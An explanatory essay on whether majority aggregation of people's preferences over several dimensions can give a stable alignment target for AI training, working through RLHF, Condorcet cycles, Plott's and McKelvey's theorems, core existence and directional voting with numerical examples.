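# Can aggregating many people's preferences over several dimensions give AI a stable alignment target?

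## What is aggregated, and what would count as a stable target

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems behave in line with what people intend or value. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, much of this work involves collecting human judgments about a model's answers and training the model to give more of the answers people prefer. A model's alignment target is the behaviour that training pushes it towards, or the rule used to score that behaviour. A developer usually trains one model for a very large public, and the people who judge its answers disagree about matters such as how cautious and how frank it should be. Someone who sides with the majority on caution may well be in the minority on frankness. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has dealt with this kind of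 problem since the eighteenth century. Its results for disagreement over several matters at once are discouraging, but it is less clear how far they apply to AI training.

### How comparisons become a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has already learned to write by predicting text. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, describe what happens next. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each response y a single score r(y). Most developers assume that scores and choices obey the Bradley–Terry model:

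P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores predict an even split between the two responses, and a gap of 1 predicts that about 73 per cent of choices go to the higher-scoring one. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model. If this training works perfectly, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose there are only two responses, y and y′, which start out equally likely, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer y. The fitted gap in score is then about 0.41. The trained model gives y 60 per cent of the time if β is 1, but about 98 per cent of the time if β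 is 10, so a modest majority among the annotators becomes nearly uniform behaviour in the model.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Why disagreement changes the problem

A 60–40 split between responses y and y′ can arise in two ways. The annotators may all want the same response, but each misjudges the pair four times in ten. The reward model is then estimating a preference they share, and more data will make the estimate more accurate. Or 60 per cent of the annotators may firmly want y and the rest y′. More data will then give a more precise estimate of the split, but it will not settle which response the model should give. If each person supplies only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases.

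Standard RLHF assumes the first case. It treats annotators as interchangeable, as Halpern and colleagues point out, and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. This has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. Where they disagree, fitting the reward model also determines how some people's wishes trade off against other people's, which is a collective choice even if nobody intended it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function" (the loss function is the quantity that training minimises).

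Putting each pair of responses to a majority vote would at least make the voting rule explicit, but the results can be inconsistent even when each person's ranking is consistent. For example, three annotators might rank responses X, Y and Z in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The majority relation, which records the option that more than half of the people prefer in each pair, therefore forms a cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with it.

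### How social choice entered alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied two classic impossibility theorems to RLHF. The better known, proved by Kenneth Arrow in 1951, shows that with three or more options, no procedure can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and makes nobody a dictator. Mishra concluded that no unique voting rule can align a model by democratic means. He recommended that developers disclose the rule they use and build models for particular groups of users.

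A year later, in the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) took a more constructive lesson from Arrow's theorem, that a sensible rule must let people's views of a third option affect the collective ranking of the other two. Many rules do this, but they can produce different winners from the same ballots. In the paper's example, 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in a cycle, puts B first.

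By June 2026 researchers had moved from asking whether impossibility theorems apply to asking which aggregation rule a training method already implements. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports, for example, that under ideal conditions Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda scores. It also identifies two issues that classical voting theory leaves out. A reward model has to generalise from a small set of comparisons to responses that no annotator has seen, and the trained model's behaviour is what matters in the end, which good scores alone do not guarantee. Despite this theoretical work, developers still rarely use social choice mechanisms in RLHF, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026).

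Arrow's theorem is of limited use for judging stability. It concerns how a procedure handles every possible combination of rankings, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular population, with its own pattern of disagreement, will produce a cycle, or how much damage the cycle would do. Training on Borda-like scores also already abandons Arrow's condition that each pair of options be judged on its own. Spatial voting theory assumes more about what people want, which makes it possible to work out where instability arises and how large it is.

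### A space of possible behaviours

*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) traces the formal theory to Duncan Black, who in 1948 represented the motions before a committee as points in a space. In a policy space for an AI model, each point is one way the model could behave, and each dimension is an issue people disagree about. A person's ideal point is the one they like best.

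To apply this to AI, we have to decide what the points represent. Conitzer and colleagues consider several possible options for an alignment vote: settings of the model's parameters (which no voter could comprehend), single responses to a prompt, and probability distributions over responses. A point in a policy space is higher-level than any of these, since it describes the model's conduct across many conversations. Annotators compare single responses and never vote on points in this space, which is an idealisation of what their comparisons would add up to.

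Most of the theory can be illustrated with three equally large groups that judge an assistant on two axes, caution and frankness. Group A has its ideal point at (0,0), so it wants little of either. Group B, at (6,0), wants a cautious assistant that volunteers few opinions. Group C, at (3,6), wants moderate caution and a great deal of frankness. Each group prefers whichever behaviour is closer to its ideal point, measured by straight-line distance, and any two groups form a majority.

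"Closer is better", which Miller calls Euclidean preference, is a strong assumption. It gives the two axes equal weight and implies that how frank a group wants the assistant to be does not depend on how cautious it is. Real judgments can violate this independence. Stanford's online textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of a highly helpful response that cannot avoid some risk of harm, so annotators cannot judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The assumption is convenient because it makes the arithmetic easy to check.

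If only caution is in dispute, the ideal points are 0 for A, 3 for C and 6 for B, so C is the median. A and C both prefer 3 to any higher level of caution, and B and C both prefer 3 to any lower level, so 3 is a Condorcet winner. This is an example of Black's median voter theorem, by which the median ideal point beats every alternative when there is an odd number of voters and a single dimension. The theorem holds even without the Euclidean assumption, as long as preferences are single-peaked, meaning that of two points on the same side of a person's ideal, the person prefers the nearer. Under that condition, majority preference also contains no cycles.

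Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's conclusion does not extend beyond one dimension. We now restore the frankness axis and consider three possible behaviours, X at (2,0), Y at (2,4) and Z at (5,2). The table gives each group's distance from each behaviour.

| Group | X (2,0) | Y (2,4) | Z (5,2) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0,0) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 | X, Y, Z |
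| B (6,0) | 4.0 | 5.7 | 2.2 | Z, X, Y |
| C (3,6) | 6.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 | Y, Z, X |

These are Condorcet's three rankings. A and B prefer X to Y, A and C prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Nobody in the example holds odd or extreme views. The cycle arises because a different pair of groups forms the majority on each comparison, and each pair wants to move the assistant in a different direction.

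### Four meanings of "stable"

Writers on voting and writers on machine learning both speak of stable outcomes, and they often mean different things. Four meanings matter for an alignment target:

1. Majority stability: no majority would replace the target with another point.
2. Procedural stability: the result does not depend on which options people compare, or in what order.
3. Convergence: repeated rounds of updating settle down.
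4. Robustness: small changes in the inputs make only small changes in the result.

Of these senses of stability, spatial voting theory has studied majority stability most. The core is the set of points that no coalition with the power to decide would replace. When the core is empty, as it is for the three groups above, every outcome faces some set of voters with "both the power and desire" to replace it, in Miller's words. Annotators have no such power over an AI company, but a developer whose target lacks majority stability can always expect a majority of the public to favour some specific revision, and a different majority to favour another after that.

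Procedural stability can fail even when every vote is honest. The economist Charles Plott studied procedures in which people divide the options into smaller sets, choose from each set, and then choose among the winners. Take X, Y and Z again. If the first round compares X with Y and Y with Z, X and Y advance and X wins the final. If it compares X with Z and Y with Z, Z and Y advance and Y wins the final. In AI training, the developer decides which pairs the annotators see. A pipeline that samples too many long or controversial responses changes the implicit voting rule, according to Stanford's chapter.

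The order of training can also matter. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) tests whether methods are commutative, meaning that two batches of feedback lead to the same model whichever comes first. DPO is commutative, but Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) is not. NLHF trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of any rival model. The analysis deliberately leaves out how real models generalise from one response to similar ones, so the failure comes from the aggregation rule alone. A developer who trains in stages with NLHF could therefore get a different model by reordering the stages.

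NLHF looks better on convergence. Training approaches an equilibrium by having the model compete against versions of itself, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model ensures that this equilibrium exists and is unique. This does not prove that a practical training run will reach it. Convergence also does not imply majority stability. Bradley–Terry fitting can have a single best solution even when majority preferences form a cycle, so a smooth training curve is no evidence that the public would not want to change the result.

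Robustness covers changes to the people, their answers and the responses on offer. Halpern and colleagues give a precise test for the last of these. When a response almost identical to an existing one is added to the comparison set, the two should get nearly equal scores, and no existing score should move by more than a small amount, which shrinks towards zero as the two responses become more similar. Standard Bradley–Terry reward learning fails this test. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases in the data depends more on sampling than on anyone's preferences. A known fix gives less weight to responses that are close to many others, but someone has to choose how to measure closeness. A large β makes the problem worse because it turns small errors in score into large changes in behaviour.

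On the caution axis alone, majority rule is stable in all four senses. The median, 3, beats every other position, and because there are no cycles, the order of votes cannot change which option wins among a given set. Each successful amendment lands closer to 3 than the last, so the group never returns to a position it has voted down. If group C's ideal point moves by 0.1, the winning point moves by 0.1, but if group B moves from 6 to 9, the winning point does not move. A developer could also achieve stability in the last three senses on any number of axes by fixing the target in advance and ignoring the annotators, so a stable target is worth having only if it still responds to what people want.

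## The core: a target no majority would replace

Suppose n people judge a model's behaviour by majority rule. A behaviour x is majority-stable, or in the core, if there is no behaviour y that more than n/2 people prefer to x. This condition is slightly weaker than being a Condorcet winner, because a behaviour in the core may tie with some of its rivals. The two conditions are equivalent when n is odd and preferences are Euclidean.

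The core is empty when groups A, B and C have ideal points at (0,0), (6,0) and (3,6). If a behaviour is not on the line through A's and B's ideal points, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both points, so A and B would vote for the change. The same is true for the other two pairs. An undefeated behaviour would therefore have to lie on all three lines, but the lines form a triangle and have no point in common.

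The point (3,2) is the average of the three ideal points and a natural compromise. The table shows each group's distance from the model before and after three successive votes.

| Change | A | B | C | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,2) to (3,1) | 3.61 → 3.16 | 3.61 → 3.16 | 4.00 → 5.00 | A and B |
| (3,1) to (2,2) | 3.16 → 2.83 | 3.16 → 4.47 | 5.00 → 4.12 | A and C |
| (2,2) to (3,2) | 2.83 → 3.61 | 4.47 → 3.61 | 4.12 → 4.00 | B and C |

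The third vote returns the model to its original behaviour. All three behaviours are moderate and close together, and two-thirds of the public consider each change an improvement.

### Plott's condition

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a point is undefeated. The argument is easiest to follow in two dimensions with Euclidean preferences. If more than half of the ideal points lie strictly on one side of a line through a candidate point x, a small enough step to that side, perpendicular to the line, brings the model closer to all of those people's ideal points, and x loses. Conversely, if some y beats x, a majority of ideal points must lie strictly on y's side of the line through x perpendicular to the direction from x to y. So x is undefeated exactly when no line through it has a majority strictly on one side.

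Suppose n is odd and no two people share an ideal point. Choose a line through x that misses every ideal point except perhaps one at x. If nobody's ideal point is at x, the line splits an odd number of people into two unequal sides, and the larger side is a majority that would replace x. Somebody's ideal point must therefore be at x. The other n − 1 people must split evenly, and must keep doing so as the line turns around x. Whenever the line sweeps over one person, that person changes sides, so somebody else on the line, on the far side of x, must cross the other way at the same moment. Everyone except the person at x therefore has a partner who wants to move the model in exactly the opposite direction.

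Only directions matter here, so one partner may be much farther from x than the other. Plott's own theorem pairs people by their utility gradients, the directions in which their satisfaction rises fastest at x, so it also holds without Euclidean distance.

A slight shift by one person can destroy the balance. Take five equally large groups with ideal points at (3,2), (0,2), (6,2), (3,0) and (3,6). The first group is at the centre and the other four form two opposed pairs, so (3,2) is undefeated. Now move the last group from (3,6) to (3.3,6). The behaviour (3.1, 1.995) beats (3,2) by three groups to two, because it is closer to the groups at (6,2), (3,0) and (3.3,6). The core is now empty, since the other four groups are at the corners of the arrangement, and at each corner all the other groups would prefer a move inwards. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, used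 a diagram to show that Plott's core points "need not survive even the slightest change in preferences". In this example, though, the new behaviour is only about a thousandth of a unit closer to the group that moved, whose vote still counts in full under the theory.

The condition loosens when several people share the ideal point x. Miller notes that x then survives as long as fewer than half of the ideal points lie on either side of any line through it. For example, if two of five people are at x, the other three don't need to be paired, as long as they aren't all on one side of any such line. A sizeable bloc that wants exactly the model's present behaviour can therefore prevent a majority from replacing it if the critics are scattered.

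### How often a core exists

Plott's condition describes individual configurations. Later researchers studied how many dimensions there can be if a core is to survive small changes in people's preferences. Norman Schofield, first alone and then with Richard McKelvey, published critical dimensions above which a core almost never exists. Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that their proofs were wrong and derived the dimensions their method implies. Saari then found the exact values for any rule under which q of n voters can decide. A core at a voter's ideal point can survive small changes only if the number of dimensions is at most 2q − n. For simple majority rule, this bound is 1 when n is odd and 2 when n is even. A larger q raises the bound, which is the basic reason supermajority rules help.

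For Euclidean preferences and more than two voters, the results come to this:

| Dimensions | Odd number of voters | Even number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A core always exists | A core always exists |
| 2 | Probability zero | Positive probability, falling fast as voters are added |
| 3 or more | Probability zero | Probability zero |

"Probability zero" means that a core exists only by coincidence, as with Plott's pairing. The exception is two dimensions with an even number of voters, where a majority needs one vote more than half, so an even split cannot replace the target. Four people in a plane always have a core. If their ideal points form a four-sided figure, the core is where the diagonals cross; if one person's ideal point is inside the triangle formed by the others, the core is that point. But this exception is of little practical use, because a core becomes very unlikely as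 the number of people grows. *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model* (Tovey, 2010) proves that if 2m ideal points are drawn independently from any distribution that puts no weight on any single line, the chance of a core is at most 2·m!/m^m. For 20 people, that limit is about 0.07 per cent.

Plott's condition carries over to very large populations, which matters because an AI model's public may number many millions. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) shows this by replacing the list of voters with a continuous distribution. At a given point x, each person has a direction in which they would most like to move. The point is undefeated if and only if, for every cone of directions, the share of people whose direction lies in the cone equals the share whose direction lies in the opposite cone.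 The theorem assumes that a negligible share of people have their ideal point exactly at x, and that utilities are differentiable and pseudoconcave. Pseudoconcavity means that if a direction offers no immediate gain at x, nothing farther along it is better than x.

For example, if people are spread evenly over the triangle with corners at A, B and C, each line from a corner to the middle of the opposite side halves the population, so only the point where these lines meet, (3,2), could be undefeated. But five-ninths of the people are below the horizontal line through (3,2), and they would vote for a slightly less frank assistant. If people were spread evenly over a disc, its centre would be undefeated. Whether an undefeated point exists therefore depends on the shape of the disagreement, and adding people without changing that shape makes no difference. *Social choice and electoral competition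 in the general spatial model* (Banks, Duggan and Le Breton, 2006) extended the results on empty cores to arbitrary populations of voters, finite or continuous.

### Cycles that cover the whole space

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that if voters have Euclidean preferences and the core is empty, some sequence of majority votes leads from any point in the space to any other. Majority voting is therefore not confined to cycling among a few compromises near the middle.

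The three groups show how such a sequence works. Any behaviour off the line through A and B loses to one just short of its mirror image across that line, because the new behaviour is slightly closer to both A and B. The same holds for the other two lines. The model is always on the same side of at least one of these lines as the centre of the triangle, and crossing that line takes it farther from the centre. Repeated majority votes can therefore move it arbitrarily far out. Once it is far enough out, all three groups prefer the chosen destination to where it is, so one last vote takes it there, even if everybody likes that destination less than the starting point.

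Three years later, McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that little of this depends on Euclidean distance. The result requires only that people have continuous utility functions and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Cycles can then generally be expected to cover virtually the whole space, except under extremely restrictive conditions. When no option beats all others, choosing from the smallest set whose members beat everything outside it rules out very little, because that set contains nearly every option.

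Schofield proved a related theorem in 1978 that people often confuse with McKelvey's. It concerns continuous paths, along which the outcome moves without jumping. Miller explains that in two dimensions such paths stay essentially within the Pareto set, the region where no change would benefit someone without harming someone else. McKelvey's sequences have to jump across the space. McKelvey's theorems are therefore the better guide when a developer compares finished models that differ greatly, while Schofield's theorem is better when training proceeds by small updates.

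Both of McKelvey's theorems show that majority votes can lead a group to an absurd outcome. They don't predict that this will happen, because somebody has to find the right proposals and put them in the right order. When the electorate is close to balanced, as measured by a small yolk, moving the outcome a long way also takes a great many votes.

### The argument about alignment targets

The claim that no alignment target can be majority-stable needs only the results on empty cores. It rests on five premises:

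1. People disagree along at least two dimensions.
2. Each person can rank any two behaviours and will back any improvement, however slight.
3. A simple majority is enough to make a change.
4. People's ideal points lack the exact balance that Plott's condition requires.
5. Any behaviour can be proposed as a replacement.

The fourth premise is the safest, since exact balance would be a coincidence. The first is an empirical matter, and counting the axes on a developer's questionnaire doesn't settle it. If everyone who wanted more caution also wanted less frankness, in fixed proportion, all the ideal points would lie on one line, and no alternative would defeat the median one by majority vote. A little scatter around the line is enough to empty the core, though majorities may then find only small improvements. The third and fifth premises describe rules that a developer can change.

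The usual definition of equilibrium also ignores what people expect to happen after the next vote, as Rubinstein (1980) pointed out in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*. In the three-vote cycle above, group B supports the move from (3,2) to (3,1). But (3,1) then loses to (2,2), which B likes less than (3,2), so a far-sighted B would vote against the first change. Rubinstein proved that if everyone is far-sighted in this way, some outcomes are stable even under assumptions that usually leave the core empty. Far-sighted voting is a reasonable assumption for a legislature, but annotators comparing two responses don't know which comparison comes next, so the short-sighted assumption seems right for training data.

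The second premise is the most vulnerable. In *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, Tovey (1992) assumed that people ignore any change that brings the outcome closer to their ideal by less than a fixed threshold, and found that an undefeated point exists whenever the threshold is larger than the radius of the yolk. In *The instability of instability of centered distributions*, Tovey (2010) made several small and plausible changes to how voters behave. With any one of these changes, the probability of stability approaches 1 as the population grows, provided that the population is drawn from a centred distribution, roughly one that is balanced around a point. The five-group example suggests that this is because a small imbalance gives a majority only small gains from replacing the centre. Three equal blocs at the corners of a triangle are not balanced in this way, however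 many people each contains.

### When people cannot compare every pair

In *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, Crès and Tvede (2025) relaxed the second premise more generally. They cite experiments, going back to 1969, in which people's preferences were incomplete or intransitive, and they allow people to leave some options unranked. They require that, for any present behaviour a, the behaviours a person strictly prefers to a all lie inside a cone with its tip at a, where every direction in the cone is within an angle α of its central axis. Under ordinary Euclidean preferences, α is 90 degrees, because a person welcomes a small step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the direction of their ideal point. A person with a smaller α backs a change only if it heads fairly directly towards what they want.

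Their main theorem says that in d dimensions a majority equilibrium, their name for a core point, exists whenever everyone's α is below

arcsin √((d + 1) / (2d))

This is 60 degrees in two dimensions and about 55 in three. It falls towards 45 as dimensions are added, so any α below 45 degrees is enough in any number of dimensions.

The proof relies on any two majorities sharing at least one member. If two changes would each win a majority, someone favours both, so the angle between the changes is less than 2α. When α is below the bound, a classical theorem in geometry implies that all the winning changes from a given point lie strictly on one side of some plane through it. The point is therefore never a blend of the alternatives that beat it, and a known existence theorem then implies that some point is unbeaten.

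In one version of the model, the angle α sets how much improvement people demand. People are unsure exactly what each behaviour amounts to, and they prefer b to a only if b's distance from their ideal point is less than sin α times a's distance. At 60 degrees, a change has to cut the distance by more than 13 per cent to win someone's support, and at 45 degrees, by more than 29 per cent.

With the 13 per cent threshold, every vote in the three-point cycle fails. Moving from (3,2) to (3,1) cuts A's and B's distances by only about 12 per cent. The average of the ideal points, (3,2), can still be defeated, because moving to (3,0) cuts those distances by 17 per cent. But (3, 1.73) is undefeated. It is the triangle's Fermat point, which has the smallest total distance to the three corners. The directions from it to A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, so the three groups' cones touch without overlapping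 and no two groups support the same change. Crès and Tvede conjecture that three voters in a plane are the worst case, which would raise the bound from 45 to 60 degrees in any number of dimensions.

They call the required departure from full preferences "modest". That seems generous for the bound they have proved, since few people would turn down a change that brought a model 20 per cent closer to what they want. Stability of this kind can also make the target depend on the starting point. If the three groups insist on a 29 per cent improvement, majority stability returns, but (3,2), (3,1) and (2,2) are all undefeated, and the model stays at whichever of them it starts from.

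The result also depends on the voting rule. In the main theorem, anyone who cannot compare an alternative with the present behaviour counts as a vote for the present behaviour. A second theorem covers votes in which only people with a strict preference take part, but it assumes that each person strictly prefers the present behaviour to anything outside their cone, which leaves hardly any pair unranked. That assumption describes attachment to the status quo rather than indecision. Standard RLHF does not count indecision in favour of the status quo. When an annotator can't choose between two responses but has to mark one, the reward model treats that comparison like any other. Incomplete preferences are a reason to expect less public pressure for change, but they make the training signal stable only if the developer records indecision and counts it in favour of the existing model.

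Crès and Tvede also have a result that makes high dimensions look helpful. They fix the number of voters at m, draw the ideal points independently and uniformly from the surface of a sphere, and let the number of dimensions grow without limit. With probability one, the average ideal point is then undefeated as long as α is below

arccos √(1 / (m + 1))

That is about 72 degrees for 10 voters, 84 for 100 and 88 for 1,000. Expressed as the improvement people demand, the thresholds are roughly 5, 0.5 and 0.05 per cent. They are this low because randomly chosen directions in a space of very many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. A majority can still find a change that suits all its members, but the change is nearly at right angles to what each of them wants, so each gains very little and slight indecision is enough to stop it.

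The theorem's assumptions fit a real public poorly. Opinions on different issues tend to go together, but a uniform distribution on a sphere has no correlations or camps. The theorem also keeps the number of people fixed while the dimensions grow. If both grow, the near-right angles persist as long as the logarithm of the number of people becomes small relative to the number of dimensions. That allows far more people than dimensions, but a public of millions that disagrees about a handful of issues is far from meeting this condition. For two dimensions, Crès and Tvede ran simulations with ideal points drawn uniformly around a circle. The centre was undefeated up to an average α of 67 degrees with 50 voters and 80 degrees with 300. The limit rises because points drawn this way become more balanced as their number grows. With three equal blocs, it stays at 60 degrees for any number of people.

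### Whether a core can be reached

If a core exists and the number of voters is odd, the core is a single point that beats every other, so one majority vote can reach it from any other point. This fails with an even number of voters. In *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters*, Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2022) proved that a single-point core inside the policy space always fails to beat at least one alternative if it is the ideal point of at most one voter.

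For example, if four equal groups are at the corners of a square, (0,0), (6,0), (6,6) and (0,6), the core is the centre, (3,3). A vote on moving the model from (3,4) to (3,3) is tied, with the two upper groups against and the two lower groups in favour. Two majority votes can still move it there by way of (3.5, 3.5). Three groups prefer (3.5, 3.5) to (3,4), and three groups then prefer (3,3) to (3.5, 3.5).

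In *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (September 2026) proved that such a detour always exists when the number of voters is even and at least four, and their preferences are Euclidean. They assume that the core is a single interior point that is no voter's ideal, and that no three ideal points lie on a line. On their route, the outcome moves back and forth across the lines that join opposed pairs of voters, circling the core until it lands on a point that the core beats.

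The theorem is a counterpart to McKelvey's, since it shows that majority votes can reach a stable point when there is one. But it covers few robust cases. In two dimensions, by Saari's results, a core that is nobody's ideal point survives small changes only when there are four voters, and with six or more it is as fragile as Plott's. As with McKelvey's theorems, somebody also has to propose the right steps. A developer whose model is at (3,4) and who only asks the public about (3,3) will get a tie every time.

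## Aggregating directions of change instead of destinations

Someone who finds an assistant preachy can usually say so without being able to describe the assistant they would prefer. The results on empty cores assume that people can rank any two behaviours, however far apart. A directional preference is a person's view of which way the model's present behaviour should change. Formally, it is the direction of the person's utility gradient at that point. A developer who changes a model in small steps may need to know only this, so it matters whether people can agree on a direction even when their combined preferences give no stable destination.

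### Angle and intensity

Matthews (1978), in *Directional and Static Equilibrium in Social Decision Processes*, represented a person's preference by an arrow s of length one. The person scores a proposed direction v, also of length one, by the inner product

u(v) = s · v = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two arrows. A proposal in exactly the preferred direction scores 1, a proposal at right angles to it scores 0, and a proposal in the opposite direction scores −1. For small steps, ordinary utility functions imply the same ranking. If two proposals v₁ and v₂ would move the model equally far, the difference in a person's satisfaction is roughly proportional to s · (v₁ − v₂).

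Matthews gave several reasons why voters might judge by direction, and the one that fits annotators best is that people may have clear preferences only about behaviour close to what they already know. Matthews also cited informal evidence from committee experiments by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, in which a candidate would ask who wanted a move into a marked rectangle. Voters whose ideal points were just inside the near edge usually said yes, although the candidate might well have moved past those points. Matthews also cited George Rabinowitz, who used survey data from the 1968 and 1972 US presidential elections to place voters and candidates on two-dimensional maps. Few candidates were near the centre of the electorate, and Rabinowitz argued that they won support by the direction of their policies, not their exact positions.

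A decade later, Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989), in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, added intensity. They assumed that most people have only a diffuse preference for a certain direction of policy, and that some hold it more strongly than others. Their formula drops the requirement that the arrows have length one:

u(C) = V · C = |V| |C| cos θ

Here the length of V represents how strongly the person feels, and the length of C represents how bold the proposal is. Linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, have the same form. *Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this differs from distance. A voter with V = (0.1, −0.1) mildly favours more spending on education and lower taxes. The policies (0.3, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.1) are equally far from V, but the first scores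 0.06 and the second −0.02, because the second moves against the voter's preferences on both issues.

Under this formula, a person always prefers a bolder proposal in a direction they like, without limit. Rabinowitz and Macdonald therefore needed a "circle of acceptability" to rule out extreme proposals. Every proposal that could survive a majority vote then lies on the edge of the circle, so these proposals are equally bold and differ only in their angles. The strength of a person's feelings doesn't affect their vote, because doubling V doubles their scores for both proposals and leaves the ranking unchanged. Intensity does matter when scores are added across people, as in Lin and colleagues' model of two competing parties, where a party's chance of winning rises with the total utility of its policy across all voters. They prove that an equilibrium exists in any number of dimensions, but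 the result assumes that one person's intensity is comparable with another's.

### When one direction beats all others

A Condorcet direction is a direction of change from a given point that no other direction beats by majority. To compare two directions c and d, draw the line that bisects the angle between them. Everyone whose preferred direction is on c's side of the line votes for c. Each choice of d gives a different line, and together these cover every line through the starting point. So c is a Condorcet direction exactly when, for every line, c's side holds at least as many preferred directions as the other side. The two sides of the line along c must balance. Plott's condition for a core is far more demanding because it requires balance on every line.

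Groups A, B and C from the earlier example have ideal points at (0,0), (6,0) and (3,6), and a model is at (3,2). We measure angles counterclockwise from the caution axis, so 0 degrees means more caution, 90 more frankness, 180 less caution and 270 less frankness. The table gives the angle between each group's preferred direction and each of three proposals.

| Group | Preferred direction | 220° | 270° | 30° |
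|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 214° | 6° | 56° | 176° |
| B | 326° | 106° | 56° | 64° |
| C | 90° | 130° | 180° | 60° |

Groups A and C prefer 220 degrees to 270, B and C prefer 30 to 220, and A and B prefer 270 to 30. The directions form a cycle, just as the destinations did. In this example, C supports 220 degrees only because it likes 270 even less, and both B and C would rather leave the model unchanged than move it in the 220 direction. If 160 replaces 220, the cycle remains, and a majority prefers each of the three directions to no change.

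From some other starting points, the groups do have a Condorcet direction. Suppose the model is at (10,3), far more cautious than anyone wants. C wants to move it at 157 degrees, A at 197 and B at 217. All three directions fit within 60 degrees, so the problem resembles a vote on a single dimension, and the middle direction, A's, beats every other. It remains the Condorcet direction until the model reaches the edge of the triangle at about (5.2, 1.6), since no Condorcet direction exists inside the triangle.

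Merrill, Grofman and Feld (1999), in *Nash equilibrium strategies in directional models of two-candidate spatial competition*, worked out when a Condorcet direction exists in two dimensions with an odd number of voters. Their result uses median lines, which have no more than half the voters strictly on either side. Apart from special cases, such as starting at a voter's ideal point, a Condorcet direction exists if only one median line passes through the starting point, but not if more do. Three pass through (3,2), one for each group, so there is no Condorcet direction there. When a Condorcet direction does exist, it points at some voter's ideal point, and its line passes through the yolk, the smallest disc that touches every median line, which is usually small and near the centre of the electorate.

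Most starting points had a Condorcet direction in simulations by Merrill and colleagues, which drew voters and starting points from the same distribution. When that distribution was uniform over a disc, 8 to 11 per cent of starting points lacked one, with electorates of 3 to 201 voters. The figure was about 2 percentage points higher with a normal distribution and about 4 points higher with a distribution that had three clusters.

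These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because the troublesome points, apart from some thin rays, are mostly in the middle of the electorate, where a developer who already tries to please everyone will probably start. With three equal blocs, the troublesome points fill the whole triangle, which contains every reasonable compromise, and adding people to each bloc doesn't shrink that region. Directional voting is good at correcting a model that is wrong in a way most people recognise, but it is much less useful for choosing between moderate models.

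Matthews's results on movement over time lead to the same conclusion. If preferences are Euclidean, a model that keeps moving in Condorcet directions at or above some minimum speed converges to the core if there is one, and otherwise enters the region where no Condorcet direction exists. Along the way, it is always getting closer to every behaviour that a majority prefers to its current one. Inside that region, no direction brings it closer to all such behaviours, and majority votes can cycle among behaviours arbitrarily close to the model's own.

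### Why a third dimension makes this fail

Suppose people also care about wordiness, all three groups want it to be 0, and the model is at (3,2,1). Everyone would welcome reducing wordiness alone, but this is not a Condorcet direction because A and B would both rather reduce frankness as well. The direction (0,−2,−1) raises their score, the cosine of the angle, from 0.27 to 0.60.

For any two groups, the directions they can't jointly improve on form a flat fan from one group's preferred arrow to the other's. Any two of the three groups are a majority, so a Condorcet direction has to be in all three fans. At (10,3) on the original plane, A's arrow is in all three. At (3,2,1), the fans are in three different planes. Any two of them share only the arrow of the group they have in common, and the third fan doesn't contain that arrow, so no direction is in all three.

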